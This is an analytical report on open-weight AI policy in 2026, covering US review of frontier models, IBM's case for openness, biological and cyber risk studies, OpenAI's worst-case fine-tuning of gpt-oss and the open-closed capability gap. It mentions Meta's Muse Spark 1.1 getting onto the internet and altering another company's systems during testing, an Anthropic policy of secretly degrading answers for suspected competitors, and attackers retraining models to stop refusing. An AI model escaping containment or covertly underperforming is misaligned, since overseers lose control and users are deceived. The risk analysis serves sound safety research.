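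At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration approved a broad launch in July, and in August it reportedly completed its framework but declined to publish it. Conner, who wrote that piece, also calls this de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner is a critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion.

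The description seems fair for the most capable closed models, because their developers have good reason to think they need permission, whatever the wording of Trump's order. In one respect this is worse than the licensing IBM opposed in 2023, because a licensing law would have had published standards and probably a right of appeal. Conner worries that officials could favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one in secret.

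Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to have their models held back, although IBM had predicted that licences would protect leaders like them and burden others. According to MacCarthy, the review has apparently not covered open-weight models.

The exemption nearly did not happen. In July some officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models, after the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. In a letter of 24 July, IBM, Nvidia, Meta and others asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. MacCarthy thinks this campaign was part of the reason for the exemption.

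The law also favours IBM's side. Stout notes that export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can download for free, and that the president's emergency economic powers exclude informational materials, an exception courts used in 2020 to block some restrictions on TikTok. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech protected by the First Amendment. Even so, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

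MacCarthy agrees with IBM that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to exempt them from safety reviews. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy finds it absurd that this should exempt the model from review. IBM can't easily disagree, since both New in 2023 and Montgomery in 2025 asked for rules that apply whether a model is open or closed.

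## What critics say about releasing powerful models, and the replies

### Early reactions to the AI Alliance

Very few of the arguments against releasing powerful models were replies to Gil. O'Brien included three sceptics in his report on the AI Alliance's launch, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, had made his comments eight months earlier. Sutskever was worried about the long term. He said an AI system might one day have "mind-bendingly powerful" capabilities and would then be too dangerous to publish. His example was a system that had learned to start its own biological laboratory.

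David Evan Harris, a scholar at Berkeley, worried that people could use existing models to spread disinformation before elections. He liked open source in most of technology but thought AI was different, and he cited the film *Oppenheimer* as a reminder to think twice before sharing discoveries widely. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a longtime critic of Meta, said that deploying these models to the public without guardrails was "completely irresponsible", an objection that, taken literally, also applies to closed chatbots.

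On the other side, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had complained that "doomsday scenarios" gave arguments to people who wanted to ban open research. Neither camp said how to tell which models were too dangerous to release. Researchers have since made both arguments more carefully.

### Why a release is hard to undo

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that open source had so far done more good than harm in most software and AI. They worried about future models that could help people make biological weapons or attack essential infrastructure. They argued that developers should not publish some of these models, "at least not initially".

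Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and learns a month later that the model is very good at helping people attack power grids. The developer can take down its own download page, but thousands of people may already have copies and can pass them on. If the model had been closed, the developer could have switched it off or blocked such requests.

The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests, but anyone with the weights can run it without the original filters or retrain it to stop refusing. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, so it may never learn about an attack or who was behind it.

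The developer of an open model could publish a corrected version. Owners of ordinary software usually want a security update because the flaw puts them at risk. But a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and a criminal who wants that ability has every reason to keep the old version. This is the biggest weakness in Gil's comparison with Linux.

Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing very capable models would help attackers more than defenders. They also noted that keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. Researchers have also used open models to develop attacks that worked against closed ones.

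Some developers of open models accept most of this criticism. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. They agree that a release is irreversible and hard to monitor, and add that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. But they found no substantial evidence that open release makes humans more likely to lose control of AI. They also think the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since these models are expensive to run and modify.

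The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs an international review of AI safety research, is often counted among the critics of open release. In the review's 2025 edition, he and his co-authors warned that a developer cannot roll back every copy of a published model. But according to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), also recognises that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk. This supports judging each model separately rather than imposing a general ban.

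### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models reply that critics should count only the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it. They applied these to the automatic discovery of flaws in software:

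1. **Identify the threat.** A lone hacker, a small group or a government uses an open model to search for flaws it can exploit.
2. **Assess the risk without open models.** Attackers already have automatic tools for this, some of them free. They need to find only one useful flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. **Assess existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, protect their systems in several layers and pay outsiders to report flaws.
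4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. A closed developer can watch its users, but it would struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same.
5. **Consider new defences.** Defenders can use AI as well, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

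They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But the method does not automatically favour openness, because the same steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and these models had already caused harm.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the framework's steps. They included the paper by Seger and colleagues among the six, based on its analysis of cyberattacks. These gaps did not prove the studies wrong, but they meant that none of the six on its own had shown an increase in risk. The framework itself doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it can't be used to assess dangers that nobody has thought of.

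### Biological weapons

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, the RAND study that IBM cited, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three to plan a biological attack for an imaginary group such as a doomsday cult. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

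The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.64). No team produced a plan good enough to carry out. With so few teams, however, the researchers could have missed a fairly large effect. Judging from the reported figures, the margin of error was about one point either way, so AI might still have improved the plans by three quarters of a point.

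The study by Mouton and colleagues is also poor evidence about open weights in particular. It usefully compared AI with the internet, but it did not compare an open model with a closed one. One of the two models refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to Google. Someone with the weights could have trained that model to stop refusing.

The bigger problem is that the teams used models from the summer of 2023, which are now old. Models now do better than PhD-level experts at solving problems in laboratory work, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute. Mouton and colleagues warned that their result could change as models improved.

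Better answers on a test may still not make a beginner competent in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question in a physical laboratory. AI helped beginners start tasks and get further through them, but it did not increase the number who finished in the time allowed. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial offers IBM some reassurance and is much more relevant than the RAND study, although the mid-2025 models it tested are also well behind today's.

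### OpenAI's test of its own open model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars. They retrained the model until it refused almost no dangerous requests, without making it less capable. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

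OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would make the best open models significantly more dangerous.

OpenAI's internal safety group answered no to the first question. In the company's own biology tests, the retrained model scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on every test but one, where it scored a point higher. It was also no better than o3 at hacking, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

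On the second question, the researchers found a small increase at most. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the retrained model scored about three to five points above the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. They had not retrained DeepSeek R1 for biology, so the true difference may have been smaller.

This is much better evidence than testing whether the published version refuses bad requests, because attackers do not have to use the published version. But OpenAI wanted to release the model and did most of the testing itself. The comparison with o3 was also slightly generous, since OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" for biology.

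Wallace and colleagues pointed out a danger in relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and experts think 70 would be unacceptable. Seven developers then release one model each, every one scoring three points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added very little risk, yet the final model scores 71. Developers therefore also need to consider a model's absolute risk. This seems right, and IBM's argument from marginal risk does not answer it.

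### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

An attacker has less to recover from a model that never learned dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Before training, they used a keyword list to find and remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, with no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

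The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models still resisted this after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of text), whereas attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. This resistance is probably the most encouraging result so far for people who want to publish weights safely.

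However, the models could still answer a dangerous question if someone gave them a passage containing the answer, as a web search might. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The test attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could go on for much longer. It might have more trouble finding good training material, since the researchers' collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

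Lightly filtering a model's training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology. Filtering would probably be even less useful against hacking. Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon, which developers want to fix for every kind of work.

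### The gap and Claude Mythos

Open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. If they are far behind, publishing another one adds little danger, but people who depend on open models also get worse AI.

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months. Raschka (2026) made the newest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by measuring how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

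These figures may make open models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from seven months earlier. A long run cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real attack would be harder.

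In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened.

The gap became more important in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

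If open models are six or seven months behind, defenders have about that long to prepare, which, counting from April, would have given them until October or November 2026. AISI cautioned that open developers might not match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump on the usual schedule. Even so, a six-month head start is too short for a hospital that takes a year to update its computers.

Anthropic's restrictions gave selected defenders better tools than most attackers had, as Kapoor and colleagues had assumed in 2024. An equally capable open model would end that advantage, and its safeguards might do little to stop attackers. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, then the best open model for hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it did not refuse to help with attacks, but was much less capable than the leading American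 models.

### IBM and Konwinski reply

IBM responded to Mythos within days. Thomas called restricting access "an understandable instinct" but argued that no single company can foresee every failure or hostile use of a technology that so many others depend on. He wanted open foundations with serious governance and active maintenance.

Maintenance is a weak part of this answer because attackers can ignore model updates. Thomas also did not say whether Anthropic should have published the weights of Mythos, or how long defenders should have before someone publishes a similar model. His argument is stronger as a complaint about who gets access. A hospital outside Project Glasswing had to wait while others repaired their systems. With an open model, its engineers could search for flaws on their own computers without telling an outside company what they found. Tse and colleagues count this among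 the main benefits of open weights.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers more seriously than Thomas does. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". But he thinks critics have paid too little attention to what happens when a few companies decide who may work with the best models.

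His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. This is a fair criticism of closed development, since outsiders may not be able to tell safety restrictions from commercial ones.

Konwinski proposes a "research commons" in which universities, companies and governments would share enough computing, money and talent to work on the most advanced models. He admits it could not match the budgets of the largest companies. The commons would not have to publish every model. Hundreds of independent researchers could study a dangerous model on shared computers without anyone publishing its weights. That would address much of his concern about power and most of the critics' concern that published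 weights cannot be recalled.

### Options between open and closed

Seger and colleagues recommend several arrangements of this kind. In a staged release, a developer first offers a smaller version through its own service, watches how people use and misuse it, and then offers a larger one. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards, it probably should not publish the weights, because users could remove those safeguards.

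A company can also let approved researchers fine-tune a model on its computers, or give them the weights privately. Keeping the work on its computers is safer, but the company may forbid experiments that would embarrass it. Sharing the weights allows more serious research but risks another leak like LLaMA's. Outside auditors can also test a model before release, although a company that chooses its own auditor may choose a lenient one.

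OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is a good starting point for developers that intend to publish their models. Tse and colleagues would also set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because a closed developer can catch some misuse after release. Under this rule, a company might offer a model through its own service but keep the weights private until defences had improved. It is encouraging that Z.AI helped write this, since the company makes some of the open models that are best at hacking.

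Waiting would delay start-ups' and universities' access to the weights, and Seger and colleagues warn that competitors could take a cautious developer's customers in the meantime. One developer's delay also does little for safety if another publishes an equally capable model the next week, so the leading open developers, especially those in China and the United States, would have to wait about equally long.
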